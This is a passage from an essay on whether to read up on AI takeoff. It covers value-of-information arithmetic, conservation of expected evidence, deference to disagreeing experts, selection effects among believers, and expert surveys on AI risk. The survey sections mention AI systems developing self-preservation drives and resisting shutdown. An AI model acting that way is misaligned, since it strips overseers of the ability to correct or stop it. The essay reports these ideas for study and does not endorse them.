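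An owner who doesn't read should buy the precaution for 1 unit, and so should an owner who reads and ends up at 0.30. An owner who reads and ends up at 1/30 should do without it, because the expected loss is then 20 × 1/30 = ⅔. The expected cost with reading is therefore ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75, so reading saves 0.25 units on average, before subtracting the value of the weekend spent on it.

All of this saving comes from the case in which reading changes the decision, which has a ¾ chance of happening and saves ⅓ of a unit (¾ × ⅓ = ¼). If the precaution cost only 0.5 units, it would be worth buying at any credence above 0.025. The firm should then buy it whichever result the reading gave, so the reading would save the firm nothing, however much the owner learned.

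| Price of the precaution | Best choice without reading | Expected cost without reading | Expected cost with reading | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Buy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Either | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Do without | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | Do without | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The owner's credence and the literature are the same in every row, but the value of reading ranges from a full unit where the two choices are equally good to nothing where either is clearly better. The owner therefore can't decide whether to read about takeoff by asking how important or uncertain it is.

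These guesses about where the reading might lead are invented, and a real reader would have little to base them on. But the maximum value of reading doesn't depend on them. If the owner could find out for certain whether takeoff will be fast, they would buy the precaution only when they needed it, and the expected cost would fall from 1 unit to 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. So reading can't be worth more than 0.90 units to this firm. If a unit is £1,000, that is £900 of the owner's working time.

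The time and effort of reading are easy to subtract from its expected benefit. As Pettigrew notes, the same framework lets people compare reading with gathering other evidence, or with something unrelated, like making a sandwich. The owner of this firm might do better to spend the weekend asking the supplier for a lower price.

### Having a credence before reading

The guesses in the example had to satisfy one condition: ¼ × 0.30 + ¾ × 1/30 = 0.10, which is the owner's present credence. For any claim H and possible results E₁, E₂ and so on:

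P(H) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × P(H | Eₖ)

This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. It is why the second roll of the die didn't change the probability while it was unread, and why people who expect reading more to raise or lower their estimate on average should make that change now.

Someone can follow the rule and still predict which way the evidence will probably move them, as Joe Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. A person who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won, and is about to open a newspaper with the result, should be 99 per cent sure of becoming more confident. They can't raise their confidence in advance, because there is also a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to zero. The owner is in a similar position, with a 75 per cent chance of becoming less worried and a 25 per cent chance of becoming much more worried.

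A person can even expect to become more worried about something they think won't happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8 per cent. There is an 80 per cent chance that you will see no sign at the one-mile point, and your credence will then rise to 10 per cent. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI are like this. People who expect very capable AI, and think it carries a small risk of catastrophe, should expect their worry to grow as the AI gets closer.

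But the chance that a credence will ever rise to *x* times its present value can't be more than 1/*x*, since otherwise the average of its possible future values would be higher than its present value. Someone at 10 per cent should think there is at most a 1 in 3 chance of ever reaching 30 per cent, and at most a 1 in 5 chance of reaching 50. Someone who gives fast takeoff 1 per cent, but says that reading the main papers would as likely as not take them to 20 per cent, is inconsistent, because their credence should already be at least 10 per cent. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of disaster. Someone at 99.99 per cent should see at most a 1 per cent chance of ever dropping to 99.

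Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In a report on catastrophe from misaligned AI, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. Together, these implied only about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if the systems did arrive. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than that figure would justify. He soon more than doubled his 5 per cent estimate. He thinks part of the problem was that a danger described in the abstract doesn't feel real, so people give it a probability they would abandon as soon as they saw it up close.

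A commenter on the essay calculated how often the rule allows people to change their minds. An estimate of 20 per cent should have at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30, and an estimate of 30 per cent at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20. Ten such round trips in a row should therefore have a probability of less than half a per cent. A reader who expects each new article to push them back and forth like this is probably reacting to how well the articles are written.

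Carlsmith warns against applying the arithmetic too strictly. He imagines someone who is pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato and says one in 10⁵⁰, then one in 10⁴⁰. They are then told that, by their first answer, such a large change was almost impossible. But that answer was never a considered estimate. If an old estimate was simply bad, he thinks people should admit it and correct it in full rather than move slowly to stay consistent.

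This counts against the part of the read-first norm that forbids having a credence before reading. The owner needed their credence of 0.10 to work out whether the weekend was worth £250 or nothing. That credence is also the average of the credences they think they might hold after reading, so it isn't a mistake just because reading will probably change it.

### When free evidence does harm

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false", and it is false as a claim about all evidence and all people. As Schwarz goes on to explain, the proof requires that the reading takes no money, time or effort and doesn't affect the things that determine how well each option turns out. It also requires that the person maximises expected utility and responds to what they read as they now think they should.

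The most common drawback of reading is delay. An owner who is still reading when the offer of the precaution closes is 1 unit worse off on average, and nothing they learn from the books can make up for that.

Good's result holds even without his assumption that people learn something for certain. This matters because an article about takeoff usually just makes some claim look more or less plausible. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for people who update on uncertain evidence using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

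Risk aversion is a more serious exception. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it can be irrational to look for more evidence before deciding, if the gains from good evidence don't outweigh the risk of misleading evidence. In her theory, people value a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, which they may give less weight than its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, for example, so a 0.9 chance of doing better counts as 0.81.

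The owner can be such a person. Say the reading is a little more informative than before, with a 1 in 4 chance of leading to a credence of 0.34 and a 3 in 4 chance of leading to 0.02. Someone who maximises expected utility would gain 0.45 units from it. The cautious owner would buy the precaution at 0.34 and skip it at 0.02, where going without it scores −20 + 0.98² × 20, or about −0.79, against −1 for buying. Before reading, though, the owner has to judge the whole plan of reading and then deciding. This plan has a 0.985 chance of avoiding the loss of 20 and a 0.735 chance of losing nothing, so it scores −20 + 0.985² × 19 + 0.735² × 1, or about −1.03. Buying the precaution without reading scores −1, so the owner would turn down the books even if they were free and took no time to read.

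This owner worries about giving up insurance because of evidence that is true but misleading. That is a recognisable worry, although the difference here is only 0.03 units and a less cautious person wouldn't have it. It also matters whether this sort of caution is rational. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak offers her theory as an account of ideal rationality, not as a description of how people choose. According to *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*, if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be good even for someone who cares only about having accurate credences. A critic could reasonably take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

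Imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, can cause similar trouble. Pettigrew uses an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet that the next ball drawn will be black or yellow, or you can bet that it will be red or yellow. The first bet has a 2/3 chance of winning, and the second has a chance between 1/3 and 1. If you judge bets by their worst case, you will choose the first.

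Now a bystander offers to tell you for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, your first bet wins only on black, and the chance of black could be as low as zero. The other bet wins on red, which has a chance of at least 1/3, so you would switch. You can see in advance that listening would leave you winning on red or yellow, which lowers your worst-case chance from 2/3 to 1/3, so you would pay the bystander not to tell you.

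The first bet was safe because the black and yellow balls together came to 60, and the news about yellow separates them. The owner could face the same problem if a precaution protected against both a fast takeoff and some other disaster, and the combined chance of the two was better known than the chance of either alone. If an article then ruled out the other disaster, the owner would have only the vaguer chance of a fast takeoff to go on. This situation is unusual and harms only people who choose by the worst case.

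The exception that matters most to an ordinary reader arises when they know they won't respond to evidence correctly, as Good assumed people do. Perhaps the owner finds every confident sceptic persuasive, and a weekend spent reading one would lower their credence to 0.02 whether or not the sceptic was right. They would then drop the precaution every time. By their present credence of 0.10, dropping it has an expected loss of 2 units, so even free reading would leave them 1 unit worse off than keeping the precaution. Pettigrew states the general result that if a person's present credence isn't a weighted average of the ones they might end up with, there is some decision they would rather make without the evidence.

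A biased source can still be useful for some decisions. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a company's chief executive, finance chief or operations chief has committed fraud, and the chief executive's assistant knows which of them did it. The assistant will tell the truth if either of the other two is guilty, but will blame one of them if the chief executive is. If you couldn't prosecute the chief executive anyway, you should talk to the assistant, who may tell you which of the other two did it. Similarly, a committed sceptic's book might help the owner choose between two plans for a slow takeoff, but it would be a poor guide to whether to plan for a fast one.

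People sometimes have reason not to trust the views they will hold later. Carlsmith's example is a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that once on the plane they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. On AI, Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. Kevin Dorst and colleagues found a more exact test, which Pettigrew calls Total Trust. To apply it to takeoff, the owner should ask, "If I learned only that I would give fast takeoff at least 30 per cent after reading, would I now give it at least 30 per cent?" If the answer is yes, and would be for any other threshold and any other quantity, the owner should expect reading to do no harm, apart from the time and effort it takes. If the owner would instead conclude that the book had swayed them without good reason, they should choose different books or read them alongside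 someone who disagrees.

### Knowing when to stop

According to Pettigrew, people should stop inquiring when something else they could do has a higher expected value. If they care only about one decision, this can happen long before they have answered the question, because the remaining reading may not be able to change their choice, or may take too much time or effort if it could. If they care about accuracy for its own sake, more inquiry would almost always help, and their only reason to stop is the time and effort it takes.

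The reader has to apply this to a whole reading plan rather than to one article at a time. An article that would move the owner's credence from 0.10 to either 0.06 or 0.14 is worth nothing by itself, because both numbers are above 0.05 and the decision would stay the same. But from 0.06, a second article might take the credence below 0.05, so the two together could be worth reading. Pettigrew compares this to a course of dental treatment, in which some appointments leave the patient worse off until the course is finished. The reader therefore also has to consider the chance of giving up halfway.

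What you plan to read matters too. Another article from the same website often tells you little, because you could probably have predicted what it says from the first, just as you can predict that a locked door won't open on a second pull.

Working out the value of each possible reading plan also takes time, and could use up an owner's Saturday. Research on bounded rationality studies how people with limited time and mental capacity ought to think. Its founder, Herbert Simon, shifted the question from what people should believe or prefer to how they should go about finding out. David Thorstad, the critic of fast-takeoff arguments mentioned earlier, develops this idea in *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024). In a blog summary of the book, he treats inquiry like any other activity and judges an inquiry right if it has the highest expected value of those available, given the person's evidence. A rough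 rule such as "read one good article from each side, then decide" can therefore be the rational choice, even if a person with unlimited time would do better.

Like Feldman and Conee, Thorstad strictly separates judging an inquiry from judging the beliefs it produces. So even if an owner is right to stop reading, that doesn't justify a more confident opinion.

In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Jane Friedman (2020) argues that the norms of inquiry, which she calls "zetetic" from the Greek for seeking, conflict with a standard norm of belief. She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. If she wants to figure out the number, she ought to take the necessary means, which include ignoring nearly everything else around her. The norm of inquiry therefore forbids her to stop and draw conclusions about the passers-by. But the norm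 of belief permits this, because under it a person may always form a belief for which they have excellent evidence. Friedman thinks that both norms belong to epistemology, and that epistemology's norms for inquirers are therefore incoherent.

Several philosophers have tried to remove the conflict. Thorstad replies in *Inquiry and the epistemic* that the two norms are answers to different kinds of question. Falbo (2023) argues in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* that the norms of inquiry are practical, and Haziza proposes a way to keep both sets of norms in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*. Pettigrew changes the example so that the person counting windows overhears a stranger describing numbness in the face, blurred vision and difficulty walking. She should obviously stop counting and think about what these symptoms mean, even though she still wants to know how many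 windows there are. He concludes that Friedman's norm of inquiry is false as it stands, and that thinking something through is an act whose expected value a person can compare with that of the alternatives.

Friedman argues that inquiry can make it wrong to form a belief even when the evidence supports it, but her argument doesn't justify the read-first norm. In her example, forming the belief is wrong because it takes attention away from the counting. Noting "about one in ten, from a few articles" takes a few seconds and doesn't distract anyone from reading about takeoff. Her norm also applies only to people who want to figure out the answer, so the friend can't use it to insist that an uninterested reader start inquiring.

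Holden Karnofsky's *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* offers practical advice on when to stop researching, drawn from his work on the early reports of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Each report ended with a list of questions for further investigation. When a difficult question came up, Karnofsky would ask a colleague whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on it, or write down their best guess in a few sentences, add the question to the list and move on. He says GiveWell eventually got to nearly all of the questions, but it took years.

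Karnofsky also suggests aiming for the easiest standard that would still be worth reaching. He measures a standard by how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is badly wrong or much less secure than the writer claimed. He thinks GiveWell began to satisfy its donors once a reasonably smart critic without special knowledge would have needed about ten hours. For an answer to a friend over dinner, it might be enough if a critic would need ten minutes.

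Karnofsky also recommends checking one's pace. People often research the first two or three sub-questions very thoroughly without noticing that the whole project will take years at that rate. A reader who divides the takeoff argument into five steps and spends all of Saturday on the first is on course to finish on Wednesday. A better plan is to write down a rough credence for all five steps on Saturday morning, then read about whichever step is both most doubtful and most likely to affect the decision. His advice comes from experience, not experiments, but people can follow it without knowing in advance what the reading will show.

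### How much reading a question deserves

A weaker version of the read-first norm still holds. People should read more about a question when more is at stake, when their view has more influence over what happens, and when the reading is more likely to change what they do. Multiplying roughly these quantities gave the 0.25 units in the owner's case, and it gives very different results for different people. The table is based on a unit of £1,000 and the assumption that everyone faces the same odds and would learn the same things.

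| Reader | Saving if reading changes their choice | Chance that it does | Chance that their view decides the matter | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner of the firm | £333 | 0.75 | 1 | £250 |
| One of several directors | £333 | 0.75 | 0.1 | £25 |
| Adviser on a national scheme 100,000 times as large | £33.3 million | 0.75 | 0.01 | £250,000 |
| Dinner guest with nothing to decide | £0 | 0 | 0 | £0 |

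The dinner guest may still want to read more. Thorstad counts knowledge and understanding as valuable in themselves, and many people enjoy the subject. But the guest has no duty to read, and does nothing wrong by answering "about one in ten, though I've only read a few articles". The adviser does have a duty to read, because most of the £250,000 would go to other people, who are relying on the adviser to have looked into the matter. An adviser who skipped the reading to save a weekend would be putting their own free time ahead of those people's interests.

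The adviser doesn't have to do all the reading personally. If someone else has spent years on the literature and can be trusted to report it fairly, an hour with that person may be more useful than a month of reading alone.

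## Relying on experts' conclusions without reading their arguments

An adviser who has an hour with someone who knows the takeoff literature can ask for the main arguments and judge them, which is a quick way of reading the debate. The adviser can also ask what that person thinks and adopt the answer without assessing the reasons for it. Philosophers call this deference when the other person is better placed to judge.

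Most of what people know about medicine or astronomy comes from deferring to experts, and when the experts agree, this usually works better than reading their arguments. Isa, the historian who has seen almost none of the research on smoking, would gain little from a month studying epidemiology. *Experts and Consensus*, a chapter in an introductory textbook, states the rule that a non-expert should accept a clear expert consensus as the most probable truth. When experts are sharply divided, it recommends suspending judgment or acknowledging the uncertainty. But novices can sometimes find evidence about which expert to trust. A patient whose two surgeons give opposite advice can ask how many of these operations each has done and how the patients fared.

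### A novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a novice can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. His novice has no opinion on the subject, or none worth relying on, and can't become an expert in time. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought novices could sometimes do better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

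1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what third parties think of their competence, including their qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. how often they have been right before

Novices can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because they can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But they can watch how experts answer each other in a debate. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, which a coached witness can also have. The takeoff debate offers plenty of this evidence, since Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in writing, but it takes some expertise to tell a real answer from one that only sounds good.

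Additional experts who agree add evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing that one such expert accepts it should raise a credence of 0.10 to about 0.18. If ten of them accepted it independently, the credence should rise to about 0.99, but if nine of the ten always copy the other one, it should stay at about 0.18. A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time also adds nothing if they are as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right.

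Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about opinions that aren't independent does not hold in general. It might fail if the followers chose their guru carefully, because their choice would then be evidence that he is worth following, even if they now repeat whatever he says. People who write about takeoff read one another, often on the same few websites, but they also criticise one another in public. A novice who finds a hundred of them in agreement can't easily tell how many of their opinions are independent.

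Qualifications show that earlier experts were satisfied with someone's training. No university awards a degree in predicting AI takeoffs, and it isn't obvious whether computer science or economics comes closer. To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can often find out who pays the experts on AI, but discounting everyone with an interest would leave few experts, and their interests point in different directions. An AI company gains if investors think its product will transform the world, and loses if governments think the product will escape control. A safety researcher's funding depends on people taking the danger seriously.

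Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. A novice who has seen someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning how they make the predictions. Nobody has a record like this on takeoff, but some of the people debating it also make predictions about AI that a novice can check within a year or two.

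It is also unclear whether anyone is an expert on takeoff. By Goldman's stricter definition, an expert has a large body of true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions in it. He also allows a looser sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and the leading opinions well, and many people are experts on takeoff in that sense. A later paper with the same main title, *Experts*, discusses a definition on which experts are people who can successfully help laypeople understand things. If nobody can yet work out how fast takeoff will be, nobody is an expert on that question in this sense, although people may still be able to help with smaller questions.

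### Why people who finish the arguments tend to agree

Believers in an unusual claim often say that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments, and that most people who have agree with the claim. The economist Philip Trammell explained in a blog post why this may not be a good reason to defer to the believers, though it sounds like one. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his post at length on LessWrong. Trammell's examples of such claims are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true.

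He describes a process in which someone hears arguments over several rounds. How compelling the first set seems depends on its actual strength and on chance. If it doesn't seem compelling enough, the person drops out. Otherwise, they stay, raise their remaining objections, and hear a second set of arguments in reply. Later rounds work the same way. Suppose 1,000 people start, there are five rounds, and each round persuades 60% of those who hear it.

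| Round | People who hear it | Persuaded | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

Believers can truthfully say that most people who heard every argument (78 of 130) accept the claim, but the other 922 of the original 1,000 people do not. If all 1,000 had had to hear every round, and each round had still persuaded 60% of them regardless of what they thought of the other rounds, only 78 would have accepted the whole case.

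The believers will also find the sceptics' objections unconvincing. Of the 360 people who heard round three, 216 thought the objection held by those who left was mistaken. Most listeners also rejected the objections of those who left in the other rounds, because each round persuaded a majority. So the believers can again truthfully say that most people who have heard the reply to any particular sceptic's objection think the sceptic is wrong. Trammell calls this an "extremely secure-feeling position", and believers can be in it whether or not the claim is true.

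True claims probably persuade more people than false ones. Suppose there are five rounds of argument, and each persuades 70% of its hearers if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. Of 1,000 people who start, about 168 will be persuaded in all five rounds if the claim is true, and about 31 if it is false. A novice who meets only these people will find that they all agree in either case, so their agreement is no evidence for the claim. The novice would learn a lot from finding out that 168 people remained out of 1,000. But without knowing how many started, the novice can't distinguish this from a false claim that about 5,400 people began to investigate, which would also leave about 168.

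Even the response of one person chosen at random from those who started reading the arguments can be informative. If she ends up accepting the whole case, a novice with a credence of 0.10 in the claim should raise it to about 0.37. If she drops out, the novice should lower it only to about 0.09, because most people drop out whether the claim is true or false. The conclusion of a friend who began reading about takeoff for an unrelated reason, such as a work assignment, is therefore better evidence than that of a friend the novice met at a conference on AI risk.

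Raymond Arnold, who comments on LessWrong as Raemon, replied that how critics engage with an argument is evidence, as well as whether they engage. For a while he held off accepting the arguments for AI risk, because they were complicated and he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. Over four years he read the critics, including Hanson. Many seemed not to understand or address the main points, so he took their opinions less seriously. He says he has since found critics who engage with most of the real points, although they haven't persuaded him that the risk is small.

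This is similar to Goldman's advice to watch how a debate goes, and it is reasonable up to a point. But the filter would produce poor critics even if the claim were false. In the table, 640 of the 922 sceptics left after one or two rounds, so any who write about why they left will miss the later arguments. Another commenter, 1a3orn, adds that a movement with an unconvincing or off-putting early stage will meet fewer objections later, because the people who would have objected have left. He compares this to scam emails with implausible stories, which put off everyone except the people likely to pay. Noosphere89 accepts that bad criticism counts somewhat in favour of a claim, but thinks selection is so strong and so hard to remove that a novice can learn only a little from bad criticism.

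Sceptics are selected in the same way, because people who start with the case against AI risk will read more of it if they find it persuasive and leave if they don't. If that case also has five rounds that each persuade 60%, 78 people will remain who have heard everything, agree with one another, and know an answer to every objection. A novice could visit both groups and find them equally sure.

### How well AI researchers know the arguments

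P(doom) is slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Roughly 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

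Many of them didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Even for the alignment problem, the general problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, 33% had at most heard the name.

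People who knew the vocabulary were more worried. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those familiar with the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern, because people who find the first argument persuasive would keep reading and learn the vocabulary, and the rest would not. The relationship is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People can also have thought of the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems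 would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned people something to read. Some got one of three warnings about advanced technology, and others got a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and the different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this stage, and each passage took at most five minutes to read, so the experiment can't show what a month of reading would do. It does count against the idea that most sceptics would change their minds as soon as they heard the argument.

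The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning. A novice can defer to safety researchers, who may have stayed in the field because its arguments persuaded them, or to machine-learning researchers in general, many of whom have hardly considered the question.

### What experts say when surveyed

Large surveys of machine-learning researchers partly avoid this selection effect, because they choose people who have published papers, whether or not they have finished the arguments about risk. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the research group AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to a survey in December 2024 and analysed answers from 1,580. They gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18%.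 A year earlier, the median was 5%.

Only about one in ten of the people invited to take the survey replied. Of the 1,489 whose answers on this question were pooled, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to.

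The answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions. When the survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median date for a 50% chance was 2042. When it asked when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating all of them should take 56 years longer, and AI Impacts doesn't fully understand the gap either. A novice who accepts the 2042 date is therefore relying partly on how the question was worded.

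The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. The forecast a novice got from one panel member would therefore depend a great deal on which member they asked.

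The panel used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), under which an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

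These forecasters have a short track record on AI progress, which suggests that they underestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 about a hard programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

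A similar thing happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

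A novice who defers to the panel therefore has some reason to expect AGI earlier than its median date. It is harder to judge how much earlier, because experts could underestimate test scores and still be right about how long AI will take to outperform professionals in every office job. Their mistakes also don't show that the people who predicted the fastest progress deserve more trust. Somebody would have to score both groups on the same questions to find out. The institute says it hopes to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe, which is how Goldman thinks novices should use track records.

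Estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary even more, partly because surveys define the word differently. The table includes results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Over three rounds, the 272 experts in the MIT study gave anonymous estimates, saw one another's reasoning, and revised their estimates.

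| Survey | Outcome | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
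| MIT, late 2025 | By 2030, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |

None of these figures is a credence in fast takeoff. A survey of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026 comes closer. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 26% thought that AI able to improve itself with little human involvement already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and Cybernews asked when such AI would arrive, not how fast it would then improve. To infer a credence in fast takeoff from any of these surveys, the reader would need an argument about how the questions are related, but deferring to experts was meant to spare the reader such arguments.

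Statements by famous individuals are easier to find, but journalists favour the striking ones. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. He thinks a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but also says, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating such probabilities. A novice who adopts Hinton's 10% is relying on his judgment, which may be excellent, but not on a calculation that anyone could check.

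### When the experts still disagree

Suppose the reader has no reason to trust one of two takeoff experts more than the other. One gives fast takeoff a credence of 0.02 and the other gives it 0.50. Philosophers have mostly discussed what the experts themselves should do in this situation. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), Christensen imagines two friends who each work out their equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. He argues that if they are equally good at this, each should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Adam Elga defended a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), and philosophers call this approach conciliation.

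Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that conciliation ignores how good the original reasoning was. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2. One expert reads it correctly, while an equally able expert misreads it as supporting 0.8. If they average their credences, both end up at 0.5, regardless of what the evidence supported. On Kelly's total-evidence view, people should take account of both the original evidence and one another's opinions, so the expert who read the evidence correctly should usually move less. Defenders of conciliation reply that the expert who misread the evidence feels just as sure of having read it correctly.

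The dispute between Kelly and Elga matters less to someone who hasn't read the arguments. Nearly all of that person's evidence is what the experts think, so on either view they should end up somewhere between the two experts, closer to whichever seems more reliable. The views differ more once the reader has studied the arguments. Kelly would let a reader who has understood the arguments correctly lean towards the expert whose position those arguments support. Elga would have the reader ask beforehand whether they or the expert would be more likely to be right if they disagreed, and after a weekend's reading the answer is usually the expert.

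Elga allows that opponents in disputes such as the one over abortion often don't regard each other as equally reliable, because they disagree about so many related questions. The dispute over AI is similar. In Field's survey, people who expected AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always switch them off and that the risks were overstated. A novice with no view on these questions can't use them to dismiss either side.

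There is no single correct way to average the two experts' credences. The ordinary average of 0.02 and 0.50 is 0.26. If the reader instead converts each credence to odds, takes the geometric mean (the square root of their product), and converts the result back to a probability, the answer is 0.125. The owner of the firm should buy the precaution at any credence above 0.05, so both methods lead to the same decision. That decision would change only if the owner gave the more worried expert less than about 6% of the weight with ordinary averaging, or less than about 24% with the geometric mean of the odds.

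If the precaution cost 3 units instead of 1, it would be worth buying only at a credence above 0.15. It would then be worth buying at the ordinary average but not at the geometric one. An owner in that position has a practical reason to read the arguments and try to find out which expert is closer to the truth.

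## What reading and debating did to people's estimates

A supporter of the read-first norm might expect people who have read the expert debate to disagree less, since they have weighed the same arguments, and to make more accurate estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel described above, looked for both benefits by getting people who disagreed about AI to exchange arguments for weeks or months and comparing their estimates.

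### A tournament of persuasion

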